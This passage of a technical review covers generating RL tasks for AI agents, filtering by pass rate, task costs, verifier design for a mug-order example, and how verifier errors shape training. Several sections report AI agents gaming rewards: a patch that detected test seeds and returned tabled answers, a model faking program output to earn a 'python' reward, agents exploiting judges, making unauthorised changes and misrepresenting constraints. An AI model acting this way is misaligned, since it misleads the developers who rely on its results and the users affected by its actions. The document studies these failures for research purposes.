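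Simulated users can also mislead on purpose. *A Matter of TASTE* has them suggest plausible but wrong values and adds decoy records to the database. The pipeline then rechecks that the task is solvable. If repeated tries fail, it uses a milder version.

### A loop that adjusts its own tasks

*ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that operate desktop programs through screenshots. The system uses the trained model's attempts to decide which tasks to make harder and which to make easier.

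Three language-model agents write and check each task. The *proposer* starts from documents about a program and writes an instruction with a verifier. The *judger* reads both and decides whether the instruction is clear and the verifier's logic makes sense. The *checker* tries the task in a running copy of the program to see whether the goal is reachable and the verifier scores the result correctly. The agents repeat the process for candidates that fail. With the full set of checks, 94.5% of the generated verifiers ran, compared with 62.3% without the language model that reviews them.

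After a first round of training, the system examines the model's attempts. If the model failed a task, the system finds the first step where it went wrong and splits the task into smaller ones, each with its own starting state and verifier. For example, if a model can recolour the text in a presentation but makes mistakes when exporting it, one of the new tasks could start with the text already recoloured.

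If the model succeeded, the system combines similar tasks in the same program into a longer one. Chaining raises the difficulty quickly. An agent that achieves each of three independent goals 80% of the time would achieve all three in about half of its attempts.

The process produced more than 24,000 verifiable tasks, and nearly 3,000 of them passed every filter for RL. Lv and colleagues report a cost of $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task. If "accepted" refers to all 24,000, each task that passed every filter cost about $8.

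RL on these tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B from 43.9% to 68.7% on OSWorld. Without the tasks derived from the model's own attempts, it reached 64.6%. Some of that 4.1-point difference could come simply from having more tasks. The generated tasks also cover the same ten application areas as OSWorld, so the model had practised in the programs it was tested on.

Expert reviewers checked 160 attempts and agreed with the verifiers on 82.5% of them. The verifiers wrongly accepted 26% of the attempts that the reviewers judged unsuccessful (11 of 43) and wrongly rejected 15% of those judged successful (17 of 117). The checker's trial run therefore leaves many verifier errors in place.

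### How often the agent should succeed

GRPO still learns nothing from a solvable task if every attempt in a group gets the same score. If the policy's pass rate is *p* and its *G* attempts are independent, they all succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

At a pass rate of 2%, the probability that 16 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁶, or about 0.72. The chance that they all succeed is negligible, so the group contains both successes and failures about 28% of the time. With 64 attempts, the probability that all fail drops to about 0.27, and the group is mixed about 73% of the time.

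| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | Nearly 100% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success only because they include more attempts. Four separate groups of 16 have the same 73% chance of producing at least one success between them.

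Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would still include some tasks at 0%, along with others at 5% and 30%, because the model may start to solve the 0% tasks as it improves.

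The same person might discard a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. The formula doesn't explain that cutoff, because nearly all groups still contain both passes and failures at that rate. More likely, the model has little left to learn from the task, and the compute is better used on a harder one.

Researchers mostly set a higher minimum pass rate than the 2% to 3% in the interviews. *DRIFT* (2026) treats 20% to 80% as the range in which GRPO works reliably, since at least 83.2% of groups then contain both successes and failures. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which trains research agents, makes eight attempts at each question before every stage of RL and keeps the question if between one and seven succeed. That filter would discard a task with a true pass rate of 2% about 85% of the time. Because the filter is repeated, a question discarded as too hard can return at a later stage, provided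 the developers test it again.

A strict filter also removes broken tasks. *LongZero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long collections of documents, found that questions the model always failed were often defective, for instance because two documents contradicted each other. It keeps only questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This filter kept 13.1% of the questions that Qwen3-8B wrote for itself.

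The best evidence for avoiding unsolved problems comes from mathematics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on three models. Training only on problems of medium difficulty raised the average score by 0.5 to 1 point over training on the full set, while training only on the hard, unsolved problems lowered it by 1.1, 5.7 and 11.2 points. This may be because a rare success on an unsolved problem is often a lucky guess, and GRPO gives it a very large weight. The results suggest that leaving out unsolved problems matters more than choosing the exact difficulty limits.

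ScaleCUA sets limits and also adjusts how often it uses each task. It first drops tasks with pass rates below 10% or above 90%. During training, it keeps a running estimate $\hat{p}$ of each remaining task's pass rate and gives the task the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

A task with a 50% success rate has a weight of 1, one at 70% has a weight of 0.73, and one at 10% or 90% has a weight of 0.28. A fifth of each batch comes from outside the preferred tasks, so that the system can still detect changes in the difficulty of those other tasks. The OSWorld score was 68.7% with this method and 63.7% without it.

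These pass rates depend on which agent attempts the tasks. Of 250 tasks, Li, He and colleagues kept the 215 that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved sometimes, but less than 80% of the time, at every scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro made its attempts by writing programs, whereas the smaller models they trained called tools directly. Those models earned no reward at the three larger scales, so their RL training had to use the smallest scale.

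### Cheap tasks and expensive training

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Mechanize's article *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that the computing spent on a task costs $2,400, more than the usual price of the task itself. The article ends by advertising jobs building environments. Mechanize sells these environments, so it profits if laboratories decide that cheap tasks cost them more in the end.

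An attempt uses 500,000 tokens, which cost $7.50 at $15 per million, the price customers paid for xAI's Grok 4. With 64 attempts in a group, one training run costs $480 per task. Erdil and colleagues assume that laboratories use each task in five runs, for a total of $2,400 per task.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would reduce the total from $2,400 to $480. The group size of 64 supposedly follows DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-AI reported 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, and that change alone would reduce the $2,400 to $600. A laboratory may also pay less for its own computing than it charges customers.

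Erdil and colleagues argue that when compute costs thousands of dollars per task, it makes little sense to save a few hundred on the task. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from generated tasks. Their point about cost is sound, since a broken task wastes the same amount of compute whatever its price. But a high price doesn't guarantee that a task works, and a developer can test a cheap task before training on it.

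Testing generated tasks also costs money. At Erdil and colleagues' prices, eight trial attempts cost $60. If one candidate in eight survives, as in ScaleCUA, and every candidate gets eight attempts, testing costs $480 per surviving task. A task that cost $1 to write would then be no cheaper than many expert-written ones. With attempts of 50,000 tokens, testing costs only $48 per surviving task. Generated tasks therefore have the clearest price advantage when attempts are short or when cheaper checks remove most bad candidates first.

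ProgAgent, which used 215 tasks, offers some support for preferring a few good tasks to many. On MCP-Atlas, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.6%, while EnvScaler's model of the same size, trained on 11,572 examples, scored 13.0%. Part of this lead comes from writing programs, since the ProgAgent version that called tools directly, as EnvScaler's does, scored 19.0%. ProgAgent's models also imitated recordings of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model than any available to EnvScaler. The result favours careful selection over quantity, but it doesn't show that experts have to write the tasks, because language models wrote all of ProgAgent's.

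Rana and Ivanov combine the two approaches. Ten practitioners who work with business-management software spent about 40 hours in total explaining their work and reviewing early tasks. Their input produced 29 workflow patterns, which the pipeline used to generate 300 tasks in about 11 minutes. The experts spent about eight minutes per task, not counting the engineers' work. By comparison, the benchmark TheAgentCompany took roughly 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. Rana and Ivanov built their tasks for testing and did not train a model on them. Their method requires jobs with explicit rules and a measurable goal, so it suits purchasing and production planning better than calming an angry customer.

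## Writing verifiers that decide whether a task was done

A verifier for a mug order can read the shop's database, but no table records whether an apology calmed an angry customer. The choice of verifier therefore depends mostly on what evidence an attempt leaves behind. Developers use six main kinds, sometimes in combination:

| Verifier | Evidence it uses | What it misses | Cost | Suitable tasks |
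|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | Records before and after the attempt | Anything outside the database, such as a false reply to the customer | Code for each task, almost nothing to run | Orders, bookings, account changes |
| Tests | How the finished program behaves | Behaviour that no test covers | Computing time for each run | Programming |
| Answer matching | The final reply | How the agent got there; right answers in other words | Almost nothing | Questions with one short answer |
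| LLM judge | Transcript or screenshots | Changes that neither shows | A model call per attempt | Live websites, open-ended work |
| Judge with a rubric | The same, criterion by criterion | Faults that no criterion covers | Writing the rubric, often several model calls | Reports, conversations, long tasks |
| Judge with evidence from code | Transcript plus a report on the database | Faults that appear in neither | Code for each task and a model call per attempt | Generated apps that may have bugs |

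### A verifier for the mug order

A very simple verifier looks for any order that contains a mug:

```
too_loose(after):
    for each order in after.orders:
        if the ordered product is a mug: return 1
    return 0
```

This passes the acceptance test, but it ignores the quantity and the address, and it also accepts a mug bought together with two teapots.

Another careless version compares the agent's calls with one successful recording:

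```
too_strict(calls):
    return 1 if calls == [search_products("red mug"),
                          list_addresses(),
                          create_order(17, 1, 2)]
    otherwise return 0
```

A verifier that requires an agent's tool calls to match a reference sequence will fail an agent that places the same order but uses a different search term, such as "mug", or looks up the address first. EnvScaler (Song et al.) rejects this kind of matching because most tasks have several valid routes.

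The repaired verifier ignores the route and specifies every change that the purchase may make:

```
verify(before, after):
    new = orders in after that are not in before
    if there is not exactly one new order: return 0
    order = that new order

    if order.customer is not 1:                    return 0
    if before.products[order.product]
           is not a red mug:                       return 0
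    if order.quantity is not 1:                    return 0
    if before.addresses[order.address]
           is not customer 1's current address:    return 0
    if order.status is not "placed":               return 0

    expected = copy of before
    expected.products[order.product].stock -= 1
    add order to expected.orders
    return 1 if after == expected, otherwise 0
```

The last four lines check for side effects by constructing the database that the purchase alone would produce and comparing it with the real one. If the shop also had tools for cancelling orders and editing addresses, an agent that used them would fail this check, even if it ordered the right mug and sent it to the right address.

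In a larger app, this exact comparison would have to skip fields that the software fills in automatically, such as the time of the last update, or it would reject every attempt. The verifier also contains two guesses about the customer, that "a red mug" means one mug and that it should go to the current address. Both are reasonable, but a careful task writer would state them in the instruction.

### What the agent should have left alone

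*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) verifies 507 business tasks in much the same way. Its checks accept any sequence of actions that leaves the database in the required state and reject missing, wrong or extra changes. An attempt must pass every check. In 30 of the tasks, the database doesn't record everything that matters, so the agent's final reply is also judged against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent kept something confidential.

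Checking only the final database can also miss things the agent did along the way, such as emailing the wrong person or making a change and then undoing it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks the log of successful changes against a list of permitted ones, separately from whether the agent reached the goal. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about it. A verifier that looks only for the reply would accept this.

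Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, 12.8% of the attempts that met the goal included a change nobody had authorised. Most of these came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first and the goal counted as met by default. On the 156 tasks without ambiguous requests, the share was 4.1%. Checking for unauthorised changes still reveals differences between models that a goal check misses. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its attempts and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

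*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) also compares actions instead of databases. Its tasks take place on a simulated phone, and human annotators recorded the minimal set of state-changing calls for each one. The agent can make any number of read-only calls, and order matters only where one action depends on another. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model compares free text such as the wording of an email. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, this verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone. Only 53% of the attempts that the LLM judge accepted were real successes.

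A verifier that matches actions fails when different actions have the same result. If the task were to buy two red mugs, one order for two mugs and two orders for one mug each might both be acceptable. *ARE* (2025), which describes the same verifier, assumes that no such equivalent actions exist, so the task's instruction has to rule them out.

### When the evidence is a reply or a screen

When the task is a question, the verifier can search the reply for the right answer. In the apartment task of Chae and colleagues, the reply has to include "Reed-Hill Apartments". A reply that listed every apartment in Columbus would also pass. Requiring an exact match would prevent this but would reject a correct answer written as a full sentence, so exact matching works best when the instruction specifies the format.

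Tasks on live websites usually need a judge that reads screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) compared such judges with human labels on 140 attempts. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, running on GPT-4o, accepted 45% of the failed attempts and rejected 24% of the successful ones. Switching it to GPT-5.2 mainly made it stricter, so it accepted 10% of the failed attempts but rejected 44% of the successful ones.

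Rosset and colleagues got better results by having the judge score a rubric, a list of criteria worth a set number of points each. At first, some model-written rubrics included requirements that the user had never stated. Others had overlapping criteria, so an agent that chose the wrong product could lose points for the product, the price and the contents of the cart. And when one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, it fitted the criteria to whatever the agent had done.

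Their system now writes the rubric from the task alone, before any model sees the attempt. It keeps the criteria independent and drops those that turn out not to apply, such as a fallback for an out-of-stock item when the item was in stock. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots so that important moments in a long attempt aren't missed. A separate pass looks for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty, because no rubric can list every possible mistake in advance.

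On the same 140 attempts, this verifier accepted 1% of the failures but rejected 32% of the successes. An expert built it over three weeks of experiments, and it contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. An AI agent that started with blank prompts reached about 70% of the expert's result in roughly a day.

Lyu and colleagues try to make rubrics less subjective by deriving them from recorded attempts. A strong model attempts each SynthAgent task several times, and another model call extracts the subgoals those attempts reached. If the attempts leave out too much of the planned work, the pipeline drops the task. This ties the criteria to things an agent can do, but the rubric could leave out a valid approach that the strong model never tried.

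### Judge only, code only, or both

Agent World Model (Wang et al.) uses GPT-5 to judge each attempt from the transcript and the verification code's report on the database. GPT-5 labels the attempt as completed, partially completed, an agent error or an environment error. The prompt includes a warning that the report may be empty or wrong, so GPT-5 can overrule the report.

Wang and colleagues allow this because their generated environments have bugs and tools sometimes time out. Code written for a perfect database would count these faults as the agent's failures. In one example, an agent tried to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. A strict check would have recorded a failure, but the transcript showed that the request had succeeded. They also note that even well-known human-made benchmarks, including WebArena and τ²-bench, needed corrections because their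 verifiers had misjudged attempts.

Another example shows why the judge needs the code. An error message led an agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it instead of to the original. The later calls succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the database report showed that the original event had not changed.

To compare the options, Wang and colleagues trained agents of three sizes with each verifier. The scores are percentages:

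| Model size | Verifier | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one try | τ²-bench, best of four tries | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| | Both | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
| | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| | Both | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
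| 14B | Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| | Both | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The combination was best or tied for best in all twelve comparisons. Code alone did better than a judge alone in only four of the twelve, and did worse in all four comparisons at 14B, so the table doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that code alone improves on a judge alone. Partial credit may also explain part of the combination's lead, since the combination could give 0.1 for a partly completed task, while the code-only verifier gave 1 or 0.

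The judge is cheap, at about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or some $170 for a full run of 96 steps. Its verdicts are not entirely stable, however. Wang and colleagues had three models judge the same 100 attempts five times each and counted how often at least one verdict differed from the majority:

| Judge | Attempts with a flipped verdict | Disagreement between any two verdicts |
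|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 23.7% | 11.9% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to training, where the judge evaluates each attempt once. But neither column measures accuracy, since a judge that accepted everything would never change its verdict. The test also left out GPT-5, the judge that Wang and colleagues used in training.

### The case for code alone

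Chae and colleagues reject LLM judges for VeriEnv because code gives the same verdict every time and anyone can inspect the reason for it. Their verifiers are only 76% accurate, but rerunning the lookup programs fixes the most common error. An LLM judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on one attempt in ten has no such single fault to fix. Chae and colleagues also attribute much of the need for judges to vague instructions, since a task with several acceptable answers is hard to check in code.

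*Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids judges for a similar reason. Its verifier replays the logged changes on the starting data, so other researchers can reproduce every verdict without rerunning the agent.

The policy can also learn to fool a judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on mathematics with different verifiers and used GPT-4o to check the rewards. Rewards from a small model fine-tuned as a verifier drifted away from GPT-4o's marks after about 450 iterations, while rewards from fixed rules stayed close. The fine-tuned verifier had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger judge may take longer to fool. Froger and colleagues also had to add a check to their verifier, which uses a judge only for free text, after agents exploited it during RL.

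Li, He and colleagues use code alone for ProgAgent. A Python script checks the final reply and the final state, and returns 1 only if every criterion holds. The sandbox hides the script from the agent. They could repair and audit each verifier because they kept only 215 tasks. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks, and their checking code cost $2.21 per 100 samples. The poor results of their code-only verifier may therefore be due more to cheap code in buggy environments than to the limits of code in general. A developer with thousands of unaudited tasks is probably better off with a judge that can overrule the code, while one with a few hundred carefully checked tasks may not need a judge.

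### Partial credit

If all eight attempts at a task fail, an all-or-nothing verifier gives them the same reward, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. Partial credit can still distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Song and colleagues use a language model to split each task into conditions and write a check of the final database for each one. The reward is the share of checks that pass.

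For the mug order, the four conditions might be a new order for a red mug, a quantity of one, the current address, and no other changes. Suppose four agents do nothing and four order one red mug to the old address. An all-or-nothing verifier gives all eight a 0. The checklist gives 0.25 to the agents that did nothing, because they made no other changes, and 0.75 to the rest. The advantages are −1 and +1, so the policy learns to order the mug but also to send it to the old address.

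A checklist can even reward damage. An agent that orders one mug to the old address and also cancels the teapot order would score 0.5, twice as much as an agent that does nothing. It is safer to make "no other changes" a condition for any reward, as Lyu and colleagues do with forbidden actions. Both agents would then score 0.

Making the partial reward small does not always make its effect small. Wang and colleagues give 0.1 for partial completion, and their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the scale:

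| Rewards in a group of eight | Advantage of the partial attempt | Advantage of the full success |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.1, seven 0 | +2.65 | none occurred |
| One 1, one 0.1, six 0 | −0.11 | +2.63 |

If no attempt in the group fully succeeds, the partial attempt gets the same advantage that a lone full success would. Once another attempt succeeds, the partial one falls slightly below average. Partial credit therefore has the most influence on tasks the agent cannot yet complete. It speeds up learning on those tasks, as it did on the repaired websites of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, but if a criterion is misleading, there is no successful attempt to correct it.

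### Rewards for single steps

Some mistakes are visible long before an attempt ends. Wang and colleagues stop an attempt as soon as the agent makes a malformed tool call and give that step a reward of −1. With this rule, format errors quickly became rare and the average attempt took about 27% less time. Without it, more than 20% of attempts still had format errors after 50 training steps, and the completion rate levelled off below 40%.

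The rule works well because code can detect a malformed call with certainty. But Wang and colleagues suspect that, by requiring tool calls and penalising refusals, it also made agents worse at recognising when no available tool fits. On the part of BFCLv3 that tests this, the 8B model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, although the other two models' scores barely changed.

Judging whether a well-formed step was *useful* is harder. One approach is to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. *E-valuator* (2025) warns that the scores from these models come with no guarantee about how often decisions based on them will be wrong. ToolSandbox, a benchmark described in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), instead defines milestones, which are intermediate states the agent should reach in a certain order. Milestones are easier to check, but they can penalise a valid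 route the task writer did not foresee.

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Arora, Nigam and colleagues at Uber (2026) found that when only the outcome was rewarded, the agent had misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a reward, and had made something up in 3.8%. They added checks that compare the agent's statements with what the tools returned, and the number of records before the episode with the number after. Counting records catches a spurious new ticket but misses an unwanted edit to an existing one.

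They also reward efficiency by penalizing errors, long attempts and calls identical to one that has already succeeded. In the mug shop, an agent that searched for mugs again after ordering, to confirm that the stock had fallen from five to four, would lose points for checking its work. A reward for using the expected tools carries the opposite risk, because an agent can earn it by calling the tools without using the results. Arora and colleagues report no training comparison that would show whether these rewards help overall.

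Rosset and colleagues give each attempt a process score for the quality of the work and a separate verdict on the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of its attempts by process but only 39.9% by outcome. Training on process alone would therefore reward many attempts that didn't give users what they asked for, while training on outcome alone would penalise good work whenever a login wall stopped some attempts in a group but not others.

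## Finding verifier errors and what they do to training

A verifier can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a failed attempt that the verifier accepts, such as sending a mug to the old address. A *false negative* is a correct attempt that it rejects, such as making a purchase with an unexpected search term. Researchers have measured both errors in many verifiers, but they have only recently tested how the errors affect an agent that trains on them.

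### How often verifiers are wrong

Whether a verifier more often rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones depends largely on what it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

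Software tests often accept wrong fixes. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the author of a test usually has the fix already. The test is meant to stop the old bug from returning, not to catch every wrong fix.

Gupta and Joshi's review reports that an attacking model found a wrong patch that passes on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and on at least 25% of R2E-Gym tasks. Both figures come from an early version of Rajan's (2026) *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, and later checks lowered them. On three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks that had seemed vulnerable, the attacker had submitted the real fix, which leaves 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. For R2E-Gym, the count is now between two and four of 16 tasks.

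A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got past the tests on 57.8% of the same SWE-bench tasks, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what counts as a wrong patch. Rajan counts any patch that behaves differently from the real fix on at least one input, and some of those differences are harmless. On inputs that the issue describes, the stronger attacker's rate was 21.8%.

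Unlike an attack designed to find what the tests allow, training data shows what models do without being told to cheat. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests, taken from the data that SWE-smith's developers used for SFT. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One patch detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table.

Extra tests written by a model can catch wrong solutions but may also reject correct ones. Of 105 such tests that Rajan could check, 61.9% failed on the real fix. In one run, an LLM judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Better tests can still make a large difference. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the agents' average score fell by 14.6 points.

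### How much signal is left

The two error rates combine into one number. Let $f_P$ be the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts, and $f_N$ the share of correct attempts that it rejects. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct attempt earns $1 - f_N$ on average and a failed attempt earns $f_P$. GRPO subtracts the same group average from both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged:

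$$J = (1 - f_N) - f_P = 1 - f_P - f_N$$

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, a coin toss has a *J* of 0, and a verifier that rewards failures more often than successes has a negative *J*. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that the average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a failed one by *J*/σ.

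Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 5% of the failures and rejects 10% of the successes. *J* is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85, which sounds good. In 10,000 attempts, the verdicts would be:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Failed attempts | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |

The verifier rewards 925 attempts, of which 475 (about 51%) are failures. Failures outnumber successes by so much that even a low false-positive rate produces more rewarded failures than rewarded successes.

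Training can still improve the policy if the errors are random. The mean reward is 0.0925 and σ is about 0.290. A correct attempt earns 0.90 on average, so its average advantage is (0.90 − 0.0925)/0.290, or about +2.79. A failed attempt earns 0.05 on average, so its average advantage is about −0.15. The failures that the verifier accepts push the policy the wrong way, but it rejects 19 failures for every one it accepts. The errors reduce the gap in average advantage between correct and failed attempts by about a third, from 4.59 with a perfect verifier to 2.93.

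The same arithmetic works for the verifiers whose error rates Rosset and colleagues and the ScaleCUA team measured. The last two columns give the share of rewarded attempts that would be failures at two levels of true success:

| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | At 5% success | At 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 92% | 37% |
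| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 | 77% | 15% |
| Rosset's rubric verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 22% | 1% |
| ScaleCUA's generated verifiers | 26% | 15% | 0.59 | 85% | 23% |

The rates are rough because they come from samples of 140 and 160 attempts. They suggest that false positives matter most on hard tasks, where there are many failed attempts that the verifier could wrongly accept. Filtering out tasks that the agent almost never solves therefore also removes many of the rewards for failed attempts.

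Rad and colleagues also describe how the share of failed attempts, *p*, changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, failures become rarer. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, failures take over. In this model, a positive *J* below 1 slows learning but does not lower the policy's final accuracy. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by randomly flipping rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. The direction of learning changed where *J* crossed zero.

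Real training runs, however, stop too early to make up the delay that the theory predicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the runs with a *J* of 0.3 ended at 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and at 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had their rewards flipped, only 3.8 points below its result with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although *J* is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only a delay.

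### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes that every failed attempt has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that the mug verifier never checks the address, and that 5% of failed attempts send the right mug to the old address. The error rates are the same as before and *J* is still 0.85, but every order to the old address now earns a reward. Such an order has an average advantage of about +3.13, compared with +2.79 for a correct attempt, because the verifier still rejects one correct attempt in ten. The update therefore makes the mistake more common, which raises the false-positive rate and lowers *J*. If these orders made up more than 90% of all failures, *J* would be negative.

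Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors of this kind on sums of decimal numbers. They took a perfect verifier, added one flaw at a time, and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. In two of the runs, the verifier accepted any reply that contained a particular word. The scores show how many answers were really correct, in percent:

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
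|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.4 points. Rewarding the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, far worse than before training. The model began writing Python-like code and presenting a made-up result as the program's output, rather than simply adding the word to a correct solution. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, so accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse.

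To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that replies containing the trigger would have received from a perfect verifier. If it is negative and the trigger is common at the start of training, training reinforces bad work and accuracy collapses. If it is positive, accuracy levels off because good work and lazy work earn the same reward. A rare trigger with a negative value usually fades. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the flaw did not harm it.

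Making the verifier accept fewer wrong answers did not always help. Accepting near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, gave worse results than accepting both, because the one-sided reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. Making a trigger unreliable helped more, and the models did not exploit "python" when it earned the false reward only half the time.

False negatives were much less harmful, even extreme ones. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then to get the sums right. False negatives do more harm when a verifier rejects all work on a certain kind of task, because the model then gets no signal from those tasks.

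Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step also helped: runs that would have plateaued were mostly just delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step. For agents, this suggests running an expensive verifier on a fraction of the training steps, though the experiment covers only single replies to arithmetic questions. An agent that takes dozens of actions has more chances to come across a flaw in the verifier, and it may also be able to change the files or records that the verifier reads.

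### Leaky tests that did little harm

The flaws in that experiment were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used flaws already present in MBPP, a dataset of Python exercises. Each exercise originally had about three tests, which many wrong programs pass. A later project added about 105 more per exercise. Zhang trained one group of models using the original tests and another using the added tests, with the same 250 exercises, random seeds and computing budget.

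Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests than with the added ones. On held-out exercises, where both groups were scored with the added tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.2 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.4 points ahead to 0.7 behind. In the main model's runs, nearly half of the attempts that passed the original tests but failed the added ones had real bugs. The rest failed because of quirks in the added tests. So the weak tests mostly made progress look better than it was.

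The false positives probably did little harm because they offered the model no trick to learn. Their share was as high in the first training steps as later, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. A bug that gets past three weak tests on one exercise does not help on the next, unlike the word "python", which worked on every sum.

A quick check before training also predicted where the false rewards would occur. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each exercise 16 times and counted the programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards during training. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote single functions, so the result is weak evidence about large agents that can explore their environment.

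### Training coding agents on audited tasks

In their review, Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verifier errors affect agent training. Two later papers describe training coding agents on corrected tasks.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real issues from Python projects. Two language models read every fail-to-pass check and flagged those that might reject a correct fix. A coding agent then wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the original fix in the flagged detail. The check counted as faulty only if it rejected this new fix. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a faulty check, often because it required behaviour that the issue never mentioned.

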